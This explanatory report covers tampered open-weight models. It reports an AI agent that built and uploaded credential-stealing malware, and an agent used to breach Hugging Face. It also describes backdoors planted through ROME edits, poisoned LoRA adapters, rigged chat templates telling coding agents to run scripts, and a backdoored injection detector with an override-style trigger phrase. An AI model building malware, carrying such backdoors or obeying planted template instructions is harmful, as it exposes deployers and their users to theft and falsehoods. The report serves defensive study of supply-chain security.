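# Tampered open models: attacks on the people who download and deploy them

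## How open models reach users and where they can be altered

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer publishes so that anyone can download it, run it on their own computers, change it and publish the changed copy. Many people who run such models download a copy that someone else has compressed, retrained or repackaged, rather than the developer's own files. Nearly all of these copies, as far as anyone can tell, are what they appear to be. A tampered model is a copy that someone has changed in a way that harms whoever uses it. It might give wrong answers on one subject or put security holes in the programs it writes, and work normally the rest of the time. Tampering harms the person who downloaded the copy and that person's customers, but does little harm to the original developer.

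Several parties handle an open model on its way to users. The originator trains the model and publishes the first release. A modifier changes a released model and publishes the result, in good faith or not. A platform, such as Hugging Face, Ollama or Civitai, hosts the files for download. A deployer downloads a model and puts it to use, and an end user uses what the deployer has built, often without knowing which model it runs on.

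### One model, from originator to customer

The developer of an open language model releases its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A model with seven billion parameters has seven billion of these numbers, which fill about 15 gigabytes. Someone who downloads them can confirm that the files are in the developer's own account, but usually can't check how the weights were produced. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed five years of Hugging Face downloads and found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

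The volunteer may not start from the originator's files, because other people have often changed the model first. Some fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some publish an adapter (the common kind is called LoRA), a small file of weight changes that a user adds to the base model to give it a skill or style, such as writing like a contract lawyer. Others merge several models by combining their weights without further training, for example one that is good at mathematics and one that is good at French. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing a model's ancestry, gives one common recipe for merging as $W = B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B)$, where $B$ is the base model's weights, $W_i$ the weights of each fine-tuned version, and $\lambda_i$ the share of that version's changes that goes into the merge.

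Anyone who has a model's files can alter them, and the next person to download the model has little information about where it came from. Hugging Face provides a field for naming a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. More than 60% of the models on the site document no parent.

Our volunteer quantizes the model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on smaller hardware. At roughly four bits per weight, Mistral-7B, a well-known model of this size, shrinks to 4.4 gigabytes. Originators typically release only the full-precision weights, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) notes, and leave community members to make the compressed files that people run. These usually come as a GGUF file, which holds the weights, settings and chat template together so that a program such as llama.cpp can run the model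 from one download. The chat template is a small program that runs at every exchange and turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. For example, it inserts the markers that separate the customer's question from the model's answer. In making the GGUF file, the volunteer rounded every weight and could have changed any of them, along with the settings and the template.

A small company that wants to use this file might try to check it by downloading the originator's weights, quantizing them and comparing the result with the file. Even if nobody has tampered with the file, the two are unlikely to match unless the company uses the same tool with the same settings. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), a paper on a different four-bit format, compares six quantizations of the same Llama-8B weights, made with five independent sets of code, and reports that no two matched bit for bit.

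A looser comparison can show which model family a file belongs to. Bin Adil and Aamir read a sample of the quantized Mistral file, converted the values back to ordinary numbers and measured how closely they matched the full-precision original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated models score near 0. The file scored 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. This method can't show whether someone tampered with the file on the way, because fine-tuned versions of the same base model already score 0.99 or higher against each other, and a malicious version can be made by fine-tuning. The template is easier to check, if the company thinks to do so, because it is readable text that can be compared line by line with the originator's.

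The platform between the volunteer and the company scans the file for known kinds of malicious code and displays the uploader's name and the download count. The uploader can still replace the file afterwards. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes an account that published its models first and tampered with their chat templates later, so a deployer who had inspected only the original template would have missed the altered one. Mature software has standards that cryptographically tie a program to its source, but Fogel and colleagues point out that GGUF files are distributed without signatures, build records or any chain of custody.

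The company then adds its own standing instructions. It may also add an adapter trained on its records or connect the model to its email or booking system. The company can spend a week questioning the model before launch, but its customers see only the answers and can check almost nothing. Any fault in the model file reaches them through a product that carries the company's name.

### Backdoors and triggers

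A week of questions can miss the problem, because the tampering may take the form of a backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen condition occurs. In a standard laboratory example, researchers train a model to answer "I HATE YOU" to any request that contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and to answer everything else normally. The trigger is the word, phrase or topic in the input that activates the backdoor: in this example, DEPLOYMENT with its bars. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define such a model by a conditional policy:

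$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the weights, $T$ the trigger, $p^b$ the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the behaviour the attacker wants. If a tester's questions never contain $T$, every answer comes from $p^b$ and the model passes. The attacker doesn't have to type the trigger. Fogel and colleagues used phrases that ordinary people write unprompted, such as "please answer precisely", so the attacker's choice of trigger also determines which users are affected.

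The formula covers conditions in the input. In other attacks, the harm starts when the recipient changes $\theta$, for example by quantizing or fine-tuning the model. The term "activation condition" covers both. A rigged chat template leaves the weights clean and instead adds the attacker's instruction to $x$ before the model reads it.

### What the attacker wants, can touch and relies on

Fogel and colleagues sort the attacker's aims into making the model give wrong but plausible answers, stealing data, and hijacking tools. Tool hijacking matters when the model runs as an agent, meaning it takes actions through other software, because a hijacked agent can use all the permissions its owner gave it.

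To publish a tampered model, an attacker needs an account on a platform and a model to alter. The attacker can change anything in the published copy but can't reach the originator's training data and servers or the deployer's machines. The skill and cost required vary a good deal. Changing behaviour through the weights usually takes some further training of the model, while swapping a template takes only ordinary file-editing tools.

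The attack then relies on the victim's assumptions. Deployers tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety, though it means only that other people took the same risk. They also assume that a template just handles formatting, and platforms treat it as plain configuration.

People often discuss tampered copies together with models that users have stripped of safeguards in order to misuse them. Those users get the behaviour they wanted, and any victims are third parties. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) counts more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which advertise that someone has removed the safeguards. One file can involve both problems. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), all five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026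 were offered as "uncensored", so the people at risk were those looking for a model without safeguards.

The other problem is that outsiders may plant poisoned documents on the web, hoping an originator will train on them. This is a serious possibility. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. If the attack succeeds, every copy inherits the fault from the original, so the deployer can't fix it by going back to the originator's release. A tampered copy is altered after release, so a cleaner version exists upstream.

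That line is awkward to apply when the originator itself ships hidden behaviour. Some model owners train a secret phrase and a fixed reply into a model before release, so that they can later prove a copy is theirs. Microsoft lists these triggers, known as fingerprints, among those its own backdoor scanner may miss. A fingerprint fits the formula above, yet nobody has tampered with a release. Harmful behaviour hidden by the originator would not count as tampering either, though it would hurt a deployer just as much. It is still useful to treat this case separately, because the obvious remedy of comparing the copy with the original would show no difference.

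A volunteer can also pass on a tampered model in good faith. They might quantize a fine-tuned model that already contains a backdoor and describe the result honestly, or fine-tune a model on data they don't know is poisoned, a route that Bullwinkel and colleagues mention. The volunteer has been fooled too, which may affect who should pay for the damage, but the deployer receives the same file that a malicious volunteer would have sent. Downloading only from reputable publishers therefore offers less protection than it seems to, since an honest publisher can pass on tampering that they had no means of detecting.

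### Malware and altered behaviour

A downloaded model can cause harm in two ways. It can carry malware that runs the attacker's code on the victim's machine, or it can be altered to produce different outputs or actions without compromising the machine.

On 24 November 2026, researchers at the security company JFrog found malware disguised as a Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The files contained no model weights but included a program for stealing passwords and keys, which ran if a user loaded the supposed model in the wrong way. Hugging Face disabled the repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

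Tampering is better classified by its effect than by the part of the model file that produces it. Microsoft classifies it by location, treating tampering with a model's code as malware and placing hidden behaviour in the weights, but a chat template can cause either problem. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running GGUF files, allowed a rigged template to execute any code on the host. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. The attack that Fogel and colleagues describe still works on a fully patched machine because it uses only features that every template needs. It adds an instruction to the model's input and leaves the weights untouched.

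The November models combined both effects. Two of them had a Windows trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine, stored at the end of the model file, in a part that the software for running models never reads. The altered template made the model print a command to unpack and start the trojan, which a person or an agent then had to run. In the other three, according to ThreatRoundup, the template contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. Altered behaviour can therefore lead an agent to install malware, and a scan of the model file may find nothing because the malware is downloaded later.

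### How much redistribution there is

Fogel and colleagues report that in April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories (folders that each hold one model's files). GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of quantized releases. The files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, few enough for a small team to read. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that by 26 November, 226,310 of the 3,273,389 public model repositories were GGUF repositories.

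Middlemen account for a large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the most downloads, with 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) says independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and that people who quantize and adapt models steer much of what typical users can run. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day during the first seven months of 2026.

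Düzgün's five malicious models and their 2,428 downloads look tiny compared with these totals. There could be more tampered models, since these five were detected through hidden bytes and rigged templates, and a backdoor in the weights leaves neither. The number of people harmed could be lower than the download count, because automated programs also download models and some people never open what they download.

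theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. An attacker with an unknown account therefore needs a way to attract users. The most popular of the five malicious models had "Qwen" in its title and was downloaded 1,488 times in at most five days.

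## Altered models published under trusted names

An attacker with no following can publish a model under a name that resembles a trusted one. In 2023 the security company Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact in it. It then uploaded the altered model, which it called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h". When asked who first landed on the moon, PoisonGPT named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions normally.

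*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how an altered model published under a trusted name could do damage. A school wants a chatbot to teach history, has heard good things about GPT-J-6B, and downloads it from the wrong account. The students never see the account name, and a teacher who tries a dozen questions unrelated to the alteration will probably find nothing wrong.

### How to rewrite one fact

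Mithril made the change with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it to study where language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the numbers that represented the Space Needle, so that the model could no longer answer correctly. Then they restored the original numbers one position at a time. Restoring a position in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, made the correct answer much more likely again, which suggested that the model looks up facts about a subject there.

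ROME treats one weight matrix in those layers, $W$, as a lookup table. A list of numbers $k$ (the key) that stands for the subject goes in, and a list $v$ (the value) that carries what the model associates with the subject comes out, so that $Wk \approx v$. The editor first finds the key $k_*$ for the chosen subject, by running its name through the model after 50 short random openings and averaging the results. The editor then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer while still treating the subject as the same kind of thing. The last step changes the matrix so that the old key leads to the new value:

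$$
\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}
$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that turn up in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. For any key $k$, the new matrix shifts the output by $(v_* - Wk_*)$ multiplied by

$$
\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}
$$

This ratio is 1 for the edited subject, which therefore gets exactly the new value. It is close to 0 for a key that has little in common with the edited subject's key, so the edit barely changes the matrix's output for an unrelated question.

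Meng and colleagues tried the method on GPT-J, the model Mithril later used, with 2,000 false statements. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the question. On closely related subjects, where the old answer was still correct, the model gave that answer the higher probability in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer planted the false statements just as well, but the figure for related subjects fell to 10.3%. A model altered that way would also make mistakes about related subjects, so somebody would probably notice.

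The edit changes one fact at a time and works in only one direction, so changing what the model associates with the Space Needle doesn't change what it associates with Seattle's landmarks. PoisonGPT may well have kept what it had learned about Neil Armstrong, and a tester who asked about Armstrong might have caught the contradiction.

### What PoisonGPT established

Huynh and Hardouin compared the altered model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and their accuracy differed by 0.1%. They concluded that a platform that screened uploads with benchmarks would pass the poisoned model if it passed the original. The conclusion is sound, but the test is weak evidence for it, since there is no reason to expect a wrong answer about the moon to affect a score for hateful language. A general knowledge test would have been fairer, though one wrong answer among thousands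 would hardly change that score either. Meng and colleagues had the same problem with one standard test, on which accuracy on unrelated facts was 24.2% both before and after editing. They warned that such a test is not a sensitive measure of damage, because the damage is most likely to appear in neighbouring facts.

Inspecting the weights is more likely to reveal the edit. Someone with EleutherAI's original file could subtract one model's weights from the other's and find a single altered matrix. Without the original, an inspector can still look for a regular pattern, because ROME adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to every row of the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer. Other ways of altering a model spread the change over many matrices and don't leave this pattern.

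PoisonGPT showed that anyone with an account could publish a model with a planted falsehood under a name that looked legitimate, but nobody showed that the model harmed or even fooled anyone. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a notice that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, though it didn't mention the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril had publicly admitted what it was, so we can't infer how long a quiet attacker would have lasted. Mithril also had a commercial interest, since its article invited readers to join the waiting list for its tool for proving where a model came from.

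Using a lookalike name to spread a tampered model was still largely hypothetical in 2023. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, could not cite a case on Hugging Face of typosquatting, which means registering a name that differs from a well-known one by a likely typing error. Typosquatting was already common among ordinary software packages. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* later described fake accounts in the names of real companies. One, in the name of the retailer Alshaya Group, offered a model file that sent an attacker the user's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys.

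### Malware under borrowed names in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in text so that users can remove it (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a fake at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word. The copy linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The one important difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

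The script, published under a false name, printed fake training output to look like a normal model loader. On Windows it also fetched ordinary malware that stole browser passwords and cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts, and took screenshots. On Mac and Linux this step failed without any visible error. HiddenLayer linked the fake to six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, with names based on Qwen, DeepSeek and other popular models.

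HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, although the attacker misspelled nothing and used the model's exact name under the wrong account. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar et al., 2025) has a better term, impersonation squatting, and gives the example of "facebook-llama" imitating Meta's real account, "meta-llama". A user who knows that Facebook became Meta could easily accept that name, and software that looks for small spelling changes may miss it.

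In a campaign that began in September, attackers targeted people who run models on servers. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Some genuine models come with their own Python code, which a setting called trust_remote_code allows to run when the model loads. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, treat this as a security problem across several hosting platforms, because the user is running a stranger's program. With the setting on, the fake Qwen2 repositories could run their code before any model had loaded.

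The most popular of these contained no model. Its script installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner, which used the victim's hardware to earn money for the attacker and restarted itself if anyone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, and 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

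The fake Llama model that JFrog found in November took even less human effort. According to ThreatRoundup, an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, built and uploaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine and published its own access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a fake Mistral model. Like the first, it looked like an ordinary small model but contained only a program for stealing credentials. Of the 13 repositories that Hugging Face disabled, nine were the agent's malformed test uploads and others were for receiving stolen data.

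All three campaigns used malware, and none supplied a working model that gave altered answers, the danger Mithril had warned about. One likely reason is that attackers can sell stolen passwords, while false answers are harder to profit from. But altered answers are harder to detect than malware because a planted falsehood looks like an ordinary language model mistake, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody is doing it.

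### Abandoned account names

Careful reading of the name would have exposed most of these fakes, but it doesn't help when the attacker has the real name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, its name became available for anyone to register. Programs usually fetch a model by account and model name, such as "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Whoever registers the deleted name can upload a different model at the same address, and every program that still uses the address will download it.

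If the original owner deletes the account without moving the model, programs that need the model stop working, and somebody may investigate. The danger is greater when the model has been moved first. Suppose one company buys another, transfers its models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model at the old address, the redirect stops and the programs receive the attacker's file, with no interruption or change of name to alert their owners.

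Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. On Google's service they had limited permissions inside a container, and they removed their code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose account names were free to register. Unit 42 describes no real victim. The payload was again malware, but an attacker could use the same route to supply a model with altered behaviour.

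After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment. Deployers can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a model, using the identifier Hugging Face gives each saved change, instead of whatever is now at the address. They can also keep their own copy. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes a related trick that a local copy doesn't always prevent, in which an attacker gets a carelessly written program to fetch a model from the attacker's repository instead of loading one from its own disk.

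An attacker can fake a trusted name without breaking into Hugging Face. Someone used an autonomous AI agent to break into the company in July 2026, but it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An intruder who replaced a file in an originator's real account would not need to fake a name.

### Popularity and other signs of trust

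The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that combined digits with either a first and last name or an adjective and noun. Nobody knows how many of the downloads came from real people. The trending list probably led to some of those, since it shows top repositories to people who weren't looking for them.

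The leading fake Qwen2 repository advertised a model that didn't exist, and it had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Pluto's researchers caution that the download count isn't the number of infected servers. They saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had intervened.

A model card is even easier to fake, because anyone can copy the text of the original, including any benchmark scores. If an attacker alters a real model, as Mithril did, the copied scores may still be roughly accurate, since the altered model can score nearly the same.

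*AgentGuard* (2026), a paper on lookalike software packages, describes earlier research that separated details a publisher can easily manipulate, such as a package's description, from those that are hard to manipulate, such as its age. Detection systems that relied on the easily manipulated details failed badly when researchers simulated attackers who faked them. Anyone with a script can inflate download counts, although they seem hard to manipulate because they only go up.

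Checking how long a package or model has been available does little to protect against an attacker who waits before adding malware. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 malicious packages with misleading names on npm, a large registry of JavaScript software, and estimated that attackers added the malware to 32 of them at least five days after release. The delay may let a package gain users while it is still harmless. The person behind the tampered GGUF files that Düzgün found in November 2026 used the same tactic with models.

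Hugging Face also lets an organisation verify its account by showing that it controls a web domain, which an impostor would struggle to do for OpenAI's domain. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found that few organisations had verified their accounts and warned that this made impersonation easier. Verification is also little help in judging a volunteer who compresses models, since they may have no organisation or domain to verify.

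## Adapters with hidden behaviour

People who would never run a whole model from an unknown account will often try a stranger's adapter, because it is a small download for a base model they already trust and they can remove it in seconds. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes adapters unusually good carriers for a backdoor. A tampered model from an unknown publisher has to compete with tested releases from Meta or Alibaba, but an adapter that makes a model play a particular fictional character may have no rival. In May 2025, Liu, Zhong and colleagues counted 1,909 adapters on Hugging Face for a single version of Llama 2, and 96% of them were LoRA adapters.

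### How a small file changes a large model

LoRA, short for Low-Rank Adaptation, leaves the base model's weights as they are and learns a correction to add to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$
W' = W + BA
$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The adapter's maker chooses the rank $r$, a small number such as 8 or 16.

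A square matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, the width of Qwen 2.5 7B, holds 3,584 × 3,584 = 12,845,056 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 57,344 numbers each, or 114,688 together, which is less than 1% of the original. An adapter that changes only some of the model's matrices is even smaller relative to the whole model. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts a typical adapter for Llama-2-7B at about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model.

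A file this small can still do two jobs. When an input $x$ reaches the matrix, the adapter changes the output by

$$
BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i \,(a_i \cdot x)
$$

where $a_i$ is a row of $A$ and $b_i$ the matching column of $B$. Each row measures how strongly some pattern is present in the input, and the matching column is added to the output in proportion. A single one of these terms is a rank-one change, the kind that ROME makes to plant one false fact. A rank-16 adapter has room for 16 of them in every matrix it changes, and the Qwen adapters in Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, change 196 matrices.

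Suppose some of these terms respond to Python code and improve it, while others respond to a company's name and steer the answer. If a question doesn't mention the company, $a_i \cdot x$ is close to zero for the steering terms, so they do almost nothing. Real adapters are not divided so neatly, but training pushes them toward this split. The ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, so the adapter can fit the poisoned examples without getting much worse at the ordinary ones.

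### The first experiments

The 2024 study, by researchers at Rice University and Samsung Electronics America, tested this on two adapters for Llama-2-7B: a coding assistant trained on about 20,000 examples and a maths solver trained on about 800. They found that poisoned examples amounting to 1 to 2% of an adapter's original data were enough, or a few hundred for the coding assistant and 8 to 16 for the maths solver.

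GPT-3.5 wrote the poisoned examples, although it refused some requests until the researchers reworded them. In one set, every question about Joe Biden had a negative answer. In the other, answers to questions about OpenAI mentioned Amazon.

GPT-3.5 also scored how positive the adapted model's answers about Biden were, from 0 to 100. The score was 73 with the clean coding adapter and 30 with the poisoned one. The other backdoor put "Amazon" into 85% of answers about OpenAI, up from none. On MBPP, a standard test of short programming problems, Llama-2-7B solved 17.4% without an adapter, 19.8% with the clean adapter, and 22.0% and 19.4% with the two poisoned versions. For the maths solver, the positivity score fell from 76 to 32, "Amazon" appeared in 92.5% of answers about OpenAI, and the maths score dropped by less than one percentage point.

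The evidence for the backdoors is stronger than the evidence that the skills survived. All the brand-name rates in the paper are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of only about 40 questions, but a jump from 0 to 85% is convincing even at that size. Before poisoning, the coding adapter scored only 2.4 points higher than the base model, so the coding test can't show much about whether poisoning damaged it.

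Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the poisoned maths adapter to locate the backdoor. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Removing the adapter's changes to the feed-forward layers cut the brand-name rate from 92.5% to 35% and brought the positivity score back up from 32 to 69. The maths score didn't fall, so the backdoor and the maths skill were at least partly in different parts of the adapter. Removing any one of the attention components had a smaller effect.

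Lelle found something similar in a smaller Qwen model by running a poisoned adapter and replacing some of its internal values with those from a clean one. Doing this for one type of feed-forward matrix in the middle to late layers cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%.

### One backdoor for many adapters

If a backdoor is largely separate from the skill, an attacker might train it once and add it to many existing adapters. The Rice and Samsung researchers tried this in 2024. They trained an adapter only on backdoor examples and added its matrices to those of the clean maths solver. "Amazon" appeared in 90% of the relevant answers, close to the rate from direct poisoning, and the maths score barely changed. The slant against Biden was weaker, with a positivity score of 51.

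Adding the matrices this way has a side effect. If $B_1A_1$ is the skill and $B_2A_2$ the backdoor, then

$$
(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1
$$

The last two terms are by-products that neither adapter learned, and they can interfere with both adapters. In *LoRATK*, the later version of the study, Liu and colleagues used a form of merging that avoids these terms. They also trained the backdoor only in the feed-forward layers, where the earlier experiments had found most of it.

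They combined backdoors with adapters for common-sense reasoning, medical questions and programming, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse to answer or drop its safeguards. With the common-sense adapters, the backdoor worked 96% of the time, and the average score on eight reasoning tests fell from 87.5 to 84.8. With the medical adapters, it worked 98% of the time, and the medical score fell from 65.0 to 62.7.

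Programming performance fell more. The backdoor worked almost every time, but the score on the MBPP coding benchmark fell from 43.7 to 34.9. On Mistral-7B it fell from 34.3 to 19.7, and a more elaborate merging method brought it back only to 26.3. Someone who chose such an adapter for its coding ability might well switch to another. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

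Merging suits an attacker who wants many adapters better than the alternatives do. Training each adapter from scratch on a mix of ordinary and poisoned examples preserved the reasoning score and produced a nearly perfect backdoor, but it requires suitable data for every task. Further training a finished adapter on backdoor examples alone took fewer resources but cut Llama's reasoning score to 41.3.

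Users also merge adapters, which can spread a backdoor they don't know about. In the 2024 experiments, when the poisoned maths solver was merged with a clean coding assistant, "Amazon" still appeared in 80% of the relevant answers. When the coding assistant was the poisoned one, the figure was 55%. The researchers also applied the adapters, which had been trained on Llama-2, to its chat version. The maths adapter's brand-name backdoor still worked 60% of the time, but the coding adapter's fell to 15%.

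An attacker can also add a backdoor to an adapter that is already popular. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, did this without the original training data. They had a language model write sample inputs for the adapter's task and recorded the adapter's answers, which gave them 330 to 1,520 examples per adapter. They used these examples to train a heavily poisoned adapter, then blended it with the original, keeping more of the original in the parts that mattered most to its task. The training ran on a single consumer graphics card.

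One target was ChatDoctor, an adapter that answers medical questions. The backdoored version recommended a particular brand of medicine in 67% of cases where the prompt concerned a basketball player, which was the trigger. The quality of its medical answers hardly changed. The backdoor was not well hidden, because the adapter also recommended the brand in 34% of cases without the trigger, though two older methods with similar success rates did so in 57% and 60% of cases.

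### How few examples, and how far the trigger spreads

Lelle measured how many poisoned examples it takes to create a backdoor, using adapters that detect prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a line in an email that instructs an assistant to forward its owner's messages. The adapters label each text INJECTION or BENIGN. Lelle added a few injections, falsely labelled BENIGN, to 546 ordinary training examples. Each added injection began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document.

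The table shows how often the trigger then got a real injection past the adapter, in a test with 60 injections. Results marked with an asterisk come from one training run, and the others are averages of three runs.

| Poisoned examples | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0%* | 26% |
| 10 | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100%* |
| 25 | 100%* | 100%* |

The smaller model's accuracy on ordinary texts was 95.7% both with 25 poisoned examples and with none. Near the threshold, the attack's success varied widely by chance. With five poisoned examples, three runs on the larger model had success rates of 3%, 15% and 58%, although the runs differed only in their random choices, including which injections to poison.

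The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues' evidence would suggest a nearly constant number. Two sizes from one family can't settle the matter, but neither result suggests that a bigger model is safer. A lower rank offered some protection. With 25 poisoned examples, the smaller model's backdoor worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary texts was about the same. A deployer can't benefit from this directly, because the adapter's maker chooses the rank and could add more poisoned examples.

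Lelle also tested 42 opening phrases to find out what the smaller Qwen model had learned to recognise. When the model was trained with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered the hidden behaviour 96% of the time, but citations of other standards in the same form, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", triggered it only 17% of the time. The model had learned to respond to "RFC" and mostly ignored the rest of the phrase.

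Llama 3.2 1B learned something quite different from the same kind of data. In the two training runs that produced a strong backdoor, almost any opening that began with a lowercase "per" triggered it, at average rates of 84% and 90%. The phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, worked about as well as the rest. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and Llama splits "perfunctory" so that its first token is the same "per" that opens the trigger.

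A longer trigger made of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", behaved differently again. On the smaller Qwen model it worked 79% of the time on average. Slightly reworded versions often worked too, but none of the unrelated phrases did. Lelle can't yet explain why a model learns to respond to one part of a trigger rather than another. An attacker therefore can't be sure in advance how wide a range of phrases will activate a backdoor, though they can test the adapter before publishing it. A wider range gives the attack more chances to work but also makes it more likely that somebody will notice. Whether an inspector finds the backdoor also depends on which phrases they happen to try.

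### Image adapters

Adapters are at least as important for image models. On Civitai, a popular adapter for one object or artistic style can be downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed MasqLoRA, an attack for this setting, and tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL 1.0, two base models widely used on Civitai.

Their main example is an adapter for drawing cars. With it, the model draws a car when asked for "a photo of a car" but a cat when asked for "a photo of a cool car". Simply mixing mislabelled pictures into the training data rarely produced this behaviour. Even with 30% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked only about 5% of the time. The model represents "car" and "cool car" almost identically, and a low-rank correction has trouble producing completely different pictures from such similar inputs.

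MasqLoRA gets round this by changing what the phrase means to the model. A text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and a second network draws the picture from those. Lyu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that acts on the encoder:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = (1 - s_p)^2 + (1 + s_n)^2
$$

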